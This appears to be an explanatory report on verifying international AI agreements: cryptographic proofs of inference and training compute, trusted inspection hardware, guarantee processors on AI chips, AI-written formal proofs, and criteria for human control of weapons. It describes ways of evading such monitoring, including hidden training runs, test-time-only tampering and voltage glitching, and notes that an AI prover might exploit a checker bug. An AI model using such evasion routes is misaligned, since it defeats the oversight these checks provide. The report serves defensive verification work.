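FlashProve comes with a fast proof checker written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. The team has proved that the Lean checker accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. In a dispute between governments, both sides could run the Lean checker.

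Anthropic acknowledges that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs may not match. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to read them and decide whether they describe the right thing. The team provides a visual tool to help with this.

No part of the program that produces the proofs, called the prover, has been formally verified. This is a smaller problem for the inspector than for the host. If the checking program is correct, a faulty prover cannot get a false claim accepted, and at worst the inspector does not get a proof of a true one. But a fault in the random masks could leak the host's weights, and the checking program would not detect it. A government that cares most about secrecy would want the prover verified first.

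### A proof about a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both prove facts about an integer version of the model. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent, like scientific notation, and the chips round the result of each operation. The proofs use finite-field arithmetic, which has no rounding, so both systems replace the original calculation with one in whole numbers.

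The two versions do not always choose the same next token. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of the Qwen2.5-32B model differed from the original in 13.7 percent of cases. FlashProve's version differed in 6.8 percent of cases on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. These differences do not necessarily make the model perform worse. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

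Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers don't run these integer versions. A provider that answers customers with the ordinary model may be unable to produce a proof for an honest answer, and under an arms agreement that failure would look like a violation. Song adds that the failure could also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations.

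Song, an independent researcher, proposes to check random samples of the original floating-point work, allowing for rounding at each step. This gives a weaker guarantee, because on the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would require 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. So far Song has run the full procedure only on small models.

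A simpler solution is for the provider to serve the integer version, as Solberg intends. The provider would have to accept any loss of accuracy, but every honestly computed answer would have a proof. An agreement could require this for approved models, since inspectors would then be certifying the version that runs.

### A plan for proving training

Training is much harder to prove than inference. A large training run repeats its calculation hundreds of thousands of times, and each repetition also works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. A 70-day run would then take about 96,000 years on the same chips.

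In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way around this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would prove only small, random parts of the run, but would record enough during training to do so without being able to know in advance which parts it would have to prove.

Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. The inspector then picks some of the data at random, and the developer ties the commitment to a real computation by proving one full training step on that data, while keeping the design secret.

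During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and each record includes the previous one's hash. On their own, these records would prove little, because the developer could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The inspector's taps therefore hash the messages between servers. The developer also keeps the last 100 versions of the weights, which take up 81 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

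The inspector can then challenge any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values into a proving program, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes and that 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a result are correct. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the inspector would have a 37 percent chance of noticing. That chance is probably acceptable for a limit on computation, since a few altered entries would not hide much extra work.

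The program has to sample because it checks the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checking the rounding as well. The quick test for matrices doesn't work for this arithmetic because it relies on regrouping a long sum, and rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that newer mathematics will provide a similar shortcut for rounded numbers.

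Each step's proof also carries a running total of the computation so far:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t

and the proof is valid only if F(t) is below the declared limit. Suppose a model with 405 billion weights trains on 16 million tokens per step. By the formula of six operations per weight per token, a step takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁵, the developer could prove about 257,000 steps and no more. Nothing would physically stop the chips at that point, but any further training would have no valid proof. The inspector would know this during the run, whereas a count of chip-hours might come too late.

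### How firm the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Neither figure comes from a working system. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, which slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s. The rest is mainly hashing, and their estimate assumes a faster hashing program than the one they have.

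Their 2 to 10 percent covers the developer's extra work during training, so it isn't directly comparable to Baker's 500,000. It leaves out the cost of the proofs, which they put at a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Most of the reduction comes from checking less, not from better cryptography. In their formula, the special circuits for floating-point arithmetic account for a factor of about 11. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, sampling 4,605 entries instead of checking them all reduces the work by a factor of about 58,000.

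The estimate also assumes a simple way of dividing the model among chips. Developers of the largest models usually split individual matrices across the chips in a server as well, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Forcing a fixed order in that setup currently reduces the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89 percent, and no one has built the proposed remedy yet.

The scheme does not yet cover:

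- mixture-of-experts models;
- reinforcement learning after pre-training;
- training spread over several data centres;
- messages between chips inside the same server.

The first two are serious omissions, because many leading models use both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that every later stage starts from a pre-trained model, so pre-training is the right place to begin. They list 13 open problems and think one of them could make the whole design unworkable: nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof that uses the chips' own arithmetic, since they also describe earlier systems that proved single training steps in whole numbers.

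The alternative, a special verification chip, is expected to take six to ten years. A prototype in 36 months would be much faster, but still slow compared with the pace of AI. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a compute threshold set today would have to fall by a factor of about 200 by the time the prototype was ready.

### What the proofs assume

A cryptographic proof is only as secure as the problem that a forger would have to solve. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The newer systems rely mainly on hash functions:

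| System | Hash functions |
|---|---|
| FlashProve | BLAKE2b |
| Sable | BLAKE3 and SHA-256 |
| The June 2026 training scheme | Poseidon and SHA-256 |

No known quantum attack breaks these functions, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as secure against quantum computers. Poseidon is the newest kind of design in the table. Its inventors made it efficient to use inside a proof, but cryptographers have had less time to look for attacks on it than on SHA-256. Another function can replace it in the training scheme if necessary.

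The mathematical argument for Sable's security is incomplete. It assumes that the hash function BLAKE3 gives truly random outputs, which no fixed program does. Solberg also acknowledges that one step combines published theorems in a way that no single theorem covers, though with a wide safety margin.

AI systems have recently become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a Claude model found a much better attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company published further results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind HAWK and much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. None of these results is an attack on the hash functions in the table, so the proofs described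 here are as secure as before.

The training scheme needs digital signatures because the inspector signs the developer's record before choosing what to challenge. If someone broke the signature scheme, the two sides could switch to another, and in the meantime the inspector could rely on its own copy of the record.

A weakness in a hash function would do more damage, particularly if one government found it and kept it secret. That government could forge proofs that every honest checker would accept. The parties could reduce the risk by committing to the same data with two unrelated hash functions, since a forger would then have to break both. They should also agree in advance on how to replace a hash function. For FlashProve, a replacement would require new software and another 39 minutes to compute the commitment. Records of past training would be harder to protect, because the developer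 would have to hash them again while everyone still trusted the old function.

### Work outside the proof

Even an unbreakable proof covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove. Song notes that such a proof shows the provider has a valid record of a calculation, regardless of which chips performed it.

The training scheme is tied more closely to the hardware, because its taps record real traffic between servers. But the taps cover only the cluster where inspectors have installed them, and the running total includes only the steps in the declared run. A company could do a second run elsewhere without adding to that total or telling anyone outside the company.

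Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and uses 99,000 of them to serve an approved model. The inspector asks for proofs for one in every 1,000 answers, chosen at random, and every proof passes. The other 1,000 chips could still complete a secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone. To detect this run, the inspector would have to count the chips, measure their power use or monitor their network cables, using equipment the inspector trusts.

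## Trusting the inspection equipment

An inspector who counts chips, records network traffic or measures the current in a power cable relies on a device in the host's building. The host could alter the device to give false readings. The device could also pass the host's secrets to the inspector. Either side could remove its own worry by building the device, but then the other side would have no reason to trust it.

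Arms-control specialists use "authentication" to mean the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment reports accurately. "Certification" is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its buildings and reveals only what the two sides have agreed. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that each is fairly easy alone, but doing both at once is difficult.

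The usual protection for the host is an information barrier, often a sealed computer that compares the full measurement with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) points out that barriers help with certification but make authentication harder. An inspector who saw the full measurement might notice something odd, but one who sees only a green light can't tell whether a real warhead or a rigged circuit produced it.

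### The last private inspection

Both the host and the inspector want to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A host left alone with a detector could swap a component, and an inspector left alone with it afterwards could add a transmitter. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* therefore treats equipment as belonging to whoever last had sole control of it, even if it came from an ordinary shop.

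Under New START, the host had many chances to tamper with the inspectors' equipment. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors had to send it 30 days ahead, the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and it stayed in the host's storage between visits.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets the host have the last private look but still gives the inspector reason to trust the device:

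1. The two sides design the equipment together and build several identical copies.
2. The host examines all the copies in private.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart.
5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it.

The copies of the equipment that the inspector takes home have never measured anything secret, so the host can let them leave. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector randomly picks one to use and three to take home, and the laboratory would notice any tampering. A host that tampers with all ten is certain to be caught. It does best by tampering with two, which gives a 13 percent chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home three unaltered ones. If the inspector takes home only one, the host does best by tampering with five,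 and its chance of success rises to 28 percent. Both sides also have to guard the copy chosen for the inspection until it is used, which is harder for an inspector working in someone else's country.

A hash of the device's software does not prove that the software is unaltered, because a compromised computer will simply display the hash that the inspector expects (Tolk, 2007, *Cryptography for Information Barriers*). Tolk proposes a keyed hash, which depends on a secret number as well as on the software. The inspector can supply a new number at the last moment, so that the computer cannot have stored the answer in advance, and compare the answer with one from a trusted machine. But the computer could still keep a clean copy of the software to hash while running an altered one, so the inspector would also need to know that it had no spare memory.

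MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the host wants total confidence in certification, while the inspector has to settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They think the imbalance is smaller because the two sides take turns as host and inspector, and because either can veto the design. Taking turns helps less for AI if one country is well ahead, because that country has more secrets to lose than its rival.

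### Formal methods in warhead inspection

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes their project as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to collaborate in this field. The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In 2009, Norway played a fictional nuclear power called Torland, and British inspectors representing another fictional country, Luvania, monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon there.

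An information barrier is a good subject for formal methods because it has so little to do. Suppose that it should show green if an object contains at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, and red otherwise. Write m for the measured mass and D(m) for everything the inspector can observe, including how long the light takes to come on. The inspector wants a proof that

D(m) includes a green light exactly when m ≥ 2

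The host wants a proof that

D(a) = D(b) whenever a and b are both at least 2, or both below 2

A program can satisfy one of these requirements and fail the other. A program that always shows green reveals nothing about the mass but is useless to the inspector. If a program shows the right colour but takes a second longer for each extra kilogram, the inspector can work out the mass with a stopwatch.

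*Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way of using formal methods to verify software for this kind of monitoring. It cites the tools SPARK, MALPAS and CVC4. SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada. A programmer writes the requirements next to the code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. MALPAS analyses a program without running it. CVC4 is a solver for logical formulas. An engineer could use it to try to find a mass below 2 kilograms that produces a green light, or to prove that none exists.

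American laboratories have often used simpler tools. *Tools for Authentication* (White 2008) describes Compass, a set of about 125 programs that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was building to find suspicious patterns in source code. In one example, a program prints "No" if the language is English and "Nyet" if it is Russian. Compass reports an omission if the programmer has not specified what to do for any other language. A checker like this can direct a human reader to the risky parts of a program, but code that passes every check may still do the wrong thing.

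White also recommends making the equipment simple enough to check. The old operating system MS-DOS fitted on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk, while Windows Vista needed 15 gigabytes of free space, about 10,000 times as much. Software as complex as an AI data centre's would be very hard to authenticate, which is a good reason to put the monitoring in a separate, much smaller device.

For a complete check of such a device, Brotz says, the two sides would first agree on a list of everything it should do. They would then compare each stage of development with the one before it: the source code with the list, the compiled program with the source code, and the finished circuit board with its design. At each stage they would have to confirm that the device does everything on the list and nothing else. Once they trust a compiled program, they can check later copies against it bit by bit. The earlier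 comparisons are harder because they concern what the program does, and Brotz says that in many cases the tools are still a research topic or do not exist.

*Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-year project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to identify formal methods that arms-control engineers could use. The researchers value ease of use and long-term support as well as mathematical power, since a treaty may last for decades. Sandia National Laboratories has tried replacing the sealed computer with cryptography. The prototype in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) encrypts the measurement of a mock weapon, and inspectors can later evaluate the encrypted data without seeing its contents. The Sandia team calls the prototype a proof of concept.

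Very little of this work has been used in treaties. Researchers had been studying authentication and certification for 30 years by the time Benz and Tolk reviewed the field in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018). Yet according to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors under New START mainly checked that their neutron counters responded to a test source, and did little or nothing to check whether anyone had altered the counters' software. No arms-control treaty now in force appears to rely on formally verified inspection software.

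### Random tests for tampering

Even a correct program can run on altered hardware or call an altered library. According to Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, a motivated adversary can easily defeat the existing checks for tampering. In a December 2025 paper in *Science & Global Security*, Vavrek and colleagues proposed a test of the whole device.

Their method is called differential fuzz testing. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector measures a weak radioactive source many times, with randomly chosen settings, and keeps the list of settings secret. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the same measurements in the same order. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. The inspector compares each pair of measurements with this formula:

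χ²/ν = (1/J) × sum of (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

The detector sorts gamma rays into J channels by energy, and pⱼ and p′ⱼ are its counts in channel j before and after. If the two measurements differ only by chance, the squared difference between a channel's two counts is on average about equal to their sum, so the result is close to 1. A channel that went from 1,000 counts to 1,100 would contribute 100²/2,100, or about 4.8.

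The team then attacked its own detector. In the scenario, the host removes a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead and alters the detector's software to count a tenth of the gamma rays twice. To escape notice, the altered code runs only between 2 and 3 p.m. on Friday, when the inspection is due. It replaces a function in a standard software library while the program is running, so a hash of the detector's own source code would not reveal it.

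The inspector can defend against this by randomising the detector's clock along with the other settings. The altered detector exceeded the alarm threshold, set at 2, in 38 of 100 measurements, while the unaltered detector never did. Each measurement lasted 30 seconds, with the clock set to a random time between 1 and 4 p.m. In another attack, the software adjusted any unusual total towards the expected one. With a threshold of 4, this set off the alarm 70 times out of 100, but the unaltered detector also gave one false alarm, possibly because it had just started up.

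The first attack was easy to catch because the inspector had a good idea of when it would run. If the altered code ran for one unknown hour in the week, measurements at 100 random clock times would miss it 55 percent of the time. The inspector would need about 500 measurements, taking a little over four hours, to have a 95 percent chance of hitting that hour.

A cleverer attack could be triggered only by conditions the inspector cannot easily imitate. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of code that runs only when the detector identifies plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Their tests used caesium, so they would never have triggered it. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software similarly behaved differently during official tests. Temperature changes can also cause false alarms, and the method may be of little use on a finished information barrier,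 which outputs so few bits that there is little to compare.

The original test also requires the inspector to have measured the detector before the host had access to it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing the suspect detector with a different one that stayed in the inspector's laboratory. The researchers used three detectors from two manufacturers and an attack that duplicated half the gamma rays on Sundays. Ordinary differences between detectors raised χ²/ν to between about 3 and 15, so a simple threshold no longer worked. The attack was still obvious when they plotted the results against one of the settings, but they judged this by eye, and an agreement would need a rule that both sides could apply.

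Fuzz testing, which feeds a device random inputs, complements formal verification because it tests the real device, including its wiring, and not just the parts that someone has described mathematically. However, it covers only the inputs that the inspector tries, whereas a proof covers every input. Inspectors could fuzz test a data centre's network recorder by sending it random traffic. The test could still miss altered software that is triggered only by a pattern unique to very large training runs. An inspector would find such a pattern about as hard to imitate as a warhead.

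### Guarantee processors for AI chips

In a data centre, the chips could supply some of the evidence through a basic technique called attestation. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and publishes a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it is about to run. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. A valid signature shows that a chip with that key reported running that software, and the random number shows that the report is not an old recording.

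The inspector has to trust that nobody has extracted the key and that the chip checks its software properly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common physical attack on the software check. A chip with "secure boot" runs only firmware (built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker replaces the firmware, then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement.

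Petrie and Aarne propose adding new security hardware instead of relying on existing hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) introduces their design, in which a "guarantee processor" sits between an AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, check them against agreed rules and sign a report. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If governments only want reliable reports, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. If they also want to prevent forbidden training, it has to disable the AI chip permanently when someone breaks in.

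Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the monitoring:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip or on its circuit board | Hardest to bypass | Needs the manufacturer's help and takes years |
| In a device added to existing chips | Available sooner | Easier to disconnect |
| In the chip's firmware | Needs no new hardware | Outsiders may be unable to audit it |
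| In software on the server | Quickest to introduce | Only as secure as the existing chips |

They favour replacing the network card, which connects the AI chip to the others. All the data for a large training run has to pass through it, so the guarantee processor could monitor the run without anyone having to trust the AI chip.

The design of a guarantee processor is open, so both governments could inspect it and try to prove it correct. The most important things to prove would be that:

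- it starts only with approved software;
- its private key never leaves it;
- it never undercounts the computation;
- no data gets past it unrecorded;
- its reports contain only the agreed information;
- it accepts only authorised updates.

The last of these is a good example of how a specification can go wrong. The two governments might require that the processor install an update u only if

both governments have signed u

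This looks sufficient, but both will also have signed every earlier version. If version 3 corrects a fault in version 2, the host could reinstall version 2 and exploit the fault. The rule therefore needs a second condition:

the version number of u is higher than that of the installed software

With both conditions in place, an engineer could prove that the processor never goes back to an old version, whatever messages it receives. But either government could then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign it, and a proof cannot show whether that risk is worth accepting.

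*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a study on verifying the security of OpenTitan, an open-source design for the kind of chip that checks a computer's software as it starts. A guarantee processor would have to do that job and also monitor the AI chip's traffic at full speed.

### Waiting for new chips

Petrie and Aarne give a somewhat more optimistic estimate than the six to ten years estimated for a special verification chip. They think adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers begin serious work. The one-to-four-year part is a rough guess, and the rest assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has.

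Petrie and Aarne's main answer to the long wait for built-in hardware is that governments can use devices that fit existing chips. These could be ready sooner and would need less help from the manufacturers. They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build so many data centres before 2030. Other researchers are testing network recorders and power sensors, which operators can also add to chips they already own.

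Even the lower estimate may be too optimistic for an arms agreement. Old chips that are useless for the most advanced AI can still do a lot of training. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, matching today's best models in 3.7 years will take about 1/750 of the computation it takes now. Governments would still have to find the old chips and either monitor or destroy them.

### Cheaper proofs

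Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be a sensible proposal for anything as complicated as a guarantee processor. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system) with a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, reports that verifying 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and fewer than two lines of verified code per person per working day.

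AI systems now write most of these proofs. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for the programming language Move with help from Claude. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine parts, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas.

By October 2026, formal verification was being done at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 widely used open-source libraries. Engineers already tested these libraries by feeding them random data to see whether they crashed. Claude turned the tests into theorems and proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic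 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A proof checker can verify proofs that are too long for any person to read. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

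The theorems are much weaker than the one about seL4. An information barrier that never crashes could still show green for an empty box. But OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its published standard. That kind of proof is closer to what an inspector needs.

The Anthropic project is especially relevant to inspections because it verified compiled programs, the form in which software runs. Engineers usually verify source code and then trust a compiler to translate it. Proving facts about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler and provides one of the comparisons Brotz lacked tools for. Claude's proofs were for RISC-V, an open processor design. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof about a complete Linux program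 for x86 processors. These are harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V processors but much more common.

A Chinese inspector could accept an American AI system's proofs without trusting the system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it. But the inspector would have to trust the checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now discuss whether an AI system might have exploited a bug in the checker. Each government could reduce that risk by writing its own checker.

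As proofs become easier to produce, reading the specification becomes more important. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI tool had to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language (the correct value is 45). The tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is true only because no x meets its conditions, and a proof checker would accept it. In another test the paper cites, the checker could read 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

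### What the SP1 proofs missed

Experienced engineers have made the same mistake in a real security product. SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs a program on a simulated RISC-V processor and produces a cryptographic proof that it did so correctly. Inspectors could use such a system to confirm that a host had run an agreed auditing program on its private records. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 of the processor's instructions against the official description of RISC-V.

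Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the proofs for the Ethereum Foundation and found that 51 of the 62 were complete and correct. The other 11 had several kinds of fault:

| Instructions | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| SLTI, which compares a number with a constant | The theorem's assumptions contradicted each other |
| JALR, which jumps to another part of the program | The theorem left out some valid inputs |
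| LUI, AUIPC and LD | There was no theorem |
| LB and LBU, which load one byte | The proof was unfinished |
| LH, LHU, LW and LWU, which load two or four bytes | The proof was unfinished, and the theorem described loading one byte |

The SLTI fault came from a copying error. The theorem assumed that the same table entry was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof although it established nothing. The instruction did work, and a correct proof was easy once someone removed the error.

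SP1's implementation of the JALR instruction had a bug. JALR adds two numbers to find where the program should continue, and RISC-V then requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. If the sum is 1,005, the program should continue at 1,004. SP1 left out this step and crashed because 1,005 is not a multiple of 4. The theorem did not reveal the bug because it assumed that the sum was always a multiple of 4.

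An ordinary test suite found the JALR bug. After that, Alex Hicks, a colleague of Gunton's, asked an AI agent to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they made sense, which uncovered the contradiction and the wrong specifications. Succinct has corrected JALR. Gunton reports no case in which SP1 accepted a false claim, and adds that compilers almost never produce the jumps that caused the crash. Under an arms agreement, though, a crash could still matter, because a compliant host could not produce its proof.

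The announcement also disclosed some larger gaps. The theorems cover one instruction at a time, and Succinct and Nethermind assumed without proof that SP1 combines the instructions correctly, that its memory returns what the program stored, and that certain lookup tables are right. FlashProve has a similar gap between the protocol its team proved correct and the code that runs.

Gunton recommends that engineers state a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, and record exactly which version of the software they verified. Keles would like people to say which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Two governments could follow this advice by writing the theorem, with all its assumptions, into the technical annex of their agreement. Each side's own engineers could then look for contradictions before anyone relied on the proof.

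### The chip in the rack

A proof about a guarantee processor would assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. An attacker who disturbs its voltage makes that assumption false without changing any software. OpenNET notes that Anthropic's proofs likewise do not cover malfunctioning hardware, or programs that do several things at once. The enclosure has to prevent physical attacks or at least leave evidence of them, and engineers can test it only by trying to break into it.

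The host might also install a different chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert AI chips from the factory before the guarantee processors are attached. This would be harder if the AI chip and guarantee processor were parts of a single piece of silicon. A manufacturer could also add a hidden circuit to a guarantee processor whose published design is correct. This is a serious concern for China in particular if American companies design the chips.

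The inspector could choose chips at random and take them apart, as MacArthur and colleagues suggest for warhead detectors. If 1 percent of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were fakes, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 2025 prices, 300 H100s cost about $9 million, or 0.3 percent of the price of all the chips. The inspector should choose the sample before the host installs the chips, because the host will not release a chip that has held secret weights.

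Taking a chip apart is useful only if the laboratory can tell whether it matches the design. Brotz expects comparisons of a device's behavior to leave some doubt, unlike bit-by-bit comparisons. The laboratory also can't tell what happens to the other 99,700 chips after installation, so inspectors would have to return regularly to examine a sample of the enclosures.

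## Rules about behaviour: human control of weapons and limits on what a model can do

A government might make promises about what AI systems do, such as that a person will approve every drone attack or that no model released in its territory will help anyone make a biological weapon. Counting chips or FLOP cannot show whether it is keeping either promise. A drone's targeting software can run on a chip small enough to fit on the drone, and the same drone can wait for an operator's order or fire by itself, depending on its software.

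### What Trump and Xi agreed on military AI

Bessent described the November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi in a television interview. His words, as AsiaOne quotes them, contain three different rules:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

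SI stands for "super intelligence". The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use this term for artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks out a single soldier. The rule about launching operations is much weaker, because a general could order an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets for the next month. The remaining rule depends on what counts as "major". It is also unclear whether a simple image-recognition program on a cheap drone counts as "super intelligence". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

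An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that at a meeting in Lima in 2024, the two countries agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise needs little definition because a nuclear launch is rare and everyone can recognise it, whereas drone attacks can happen hundreds of times a day.

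### The decision in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The conference was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

In October, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) adds in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons that month.

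*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's account and blames Russian objections. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

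The drafters will have to define human control, and if they want anyone to be able to check it, the definition will have to be more exact than Bessent's remarks.

### A criterion for human control

Call an attack by one weapon on one target an engagement. Write t(e) for the time of an engagement e and t(c) for the time of a command c. A possible criterion is that for every engagement e there are a person p and a command c such that

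- p had the authority to order e;
- p's screen showed the data on the target of e before p issued c;
- p issued c, and c names that target;
- 0 < t(e) − t(c) ≤ Δ, where Δ is the longest delay allowed.

This rules out attacking without an order, on an order from someone with no authority, or on an order to attack something else. But although it requires a command for every engagement, it allows several engagements to share one, so a single order to destroy a truck could justify 50 attacks on that truck over the next few minutes. If the drafters want a fresh decision each time, they have to add that no two engagements share a command.

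The choice of Δ also affects which attacks meet the criterion. Jamming often cuts the radio link to a drone, so armies want drones that can finish an attack alone after the operator has chosen the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes. With Δ at two minutes, the operator could select a truck from that distance and then lose contact, and the attack would still meet the criterion. With Δ at an hour, the attack would meet it even if a school bus had parked beside the truck in the meantime.

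Engineers could prove that the weapon itself follows part of this rule. The program that controls firing could require a digitally signed command, check that the signature belongs to an authorised operator, check that the target matches the one named in the command, check the time and then mark the command as used. This program would be small and have a precise specification, much like the update rule for a guarantee processor. The proof would not cover the program that decides whether the object ahead is the target named in the command. Drafters could also defeat the rule by defining "target" to include an area, since one command could then cover everything that moves in a valley.

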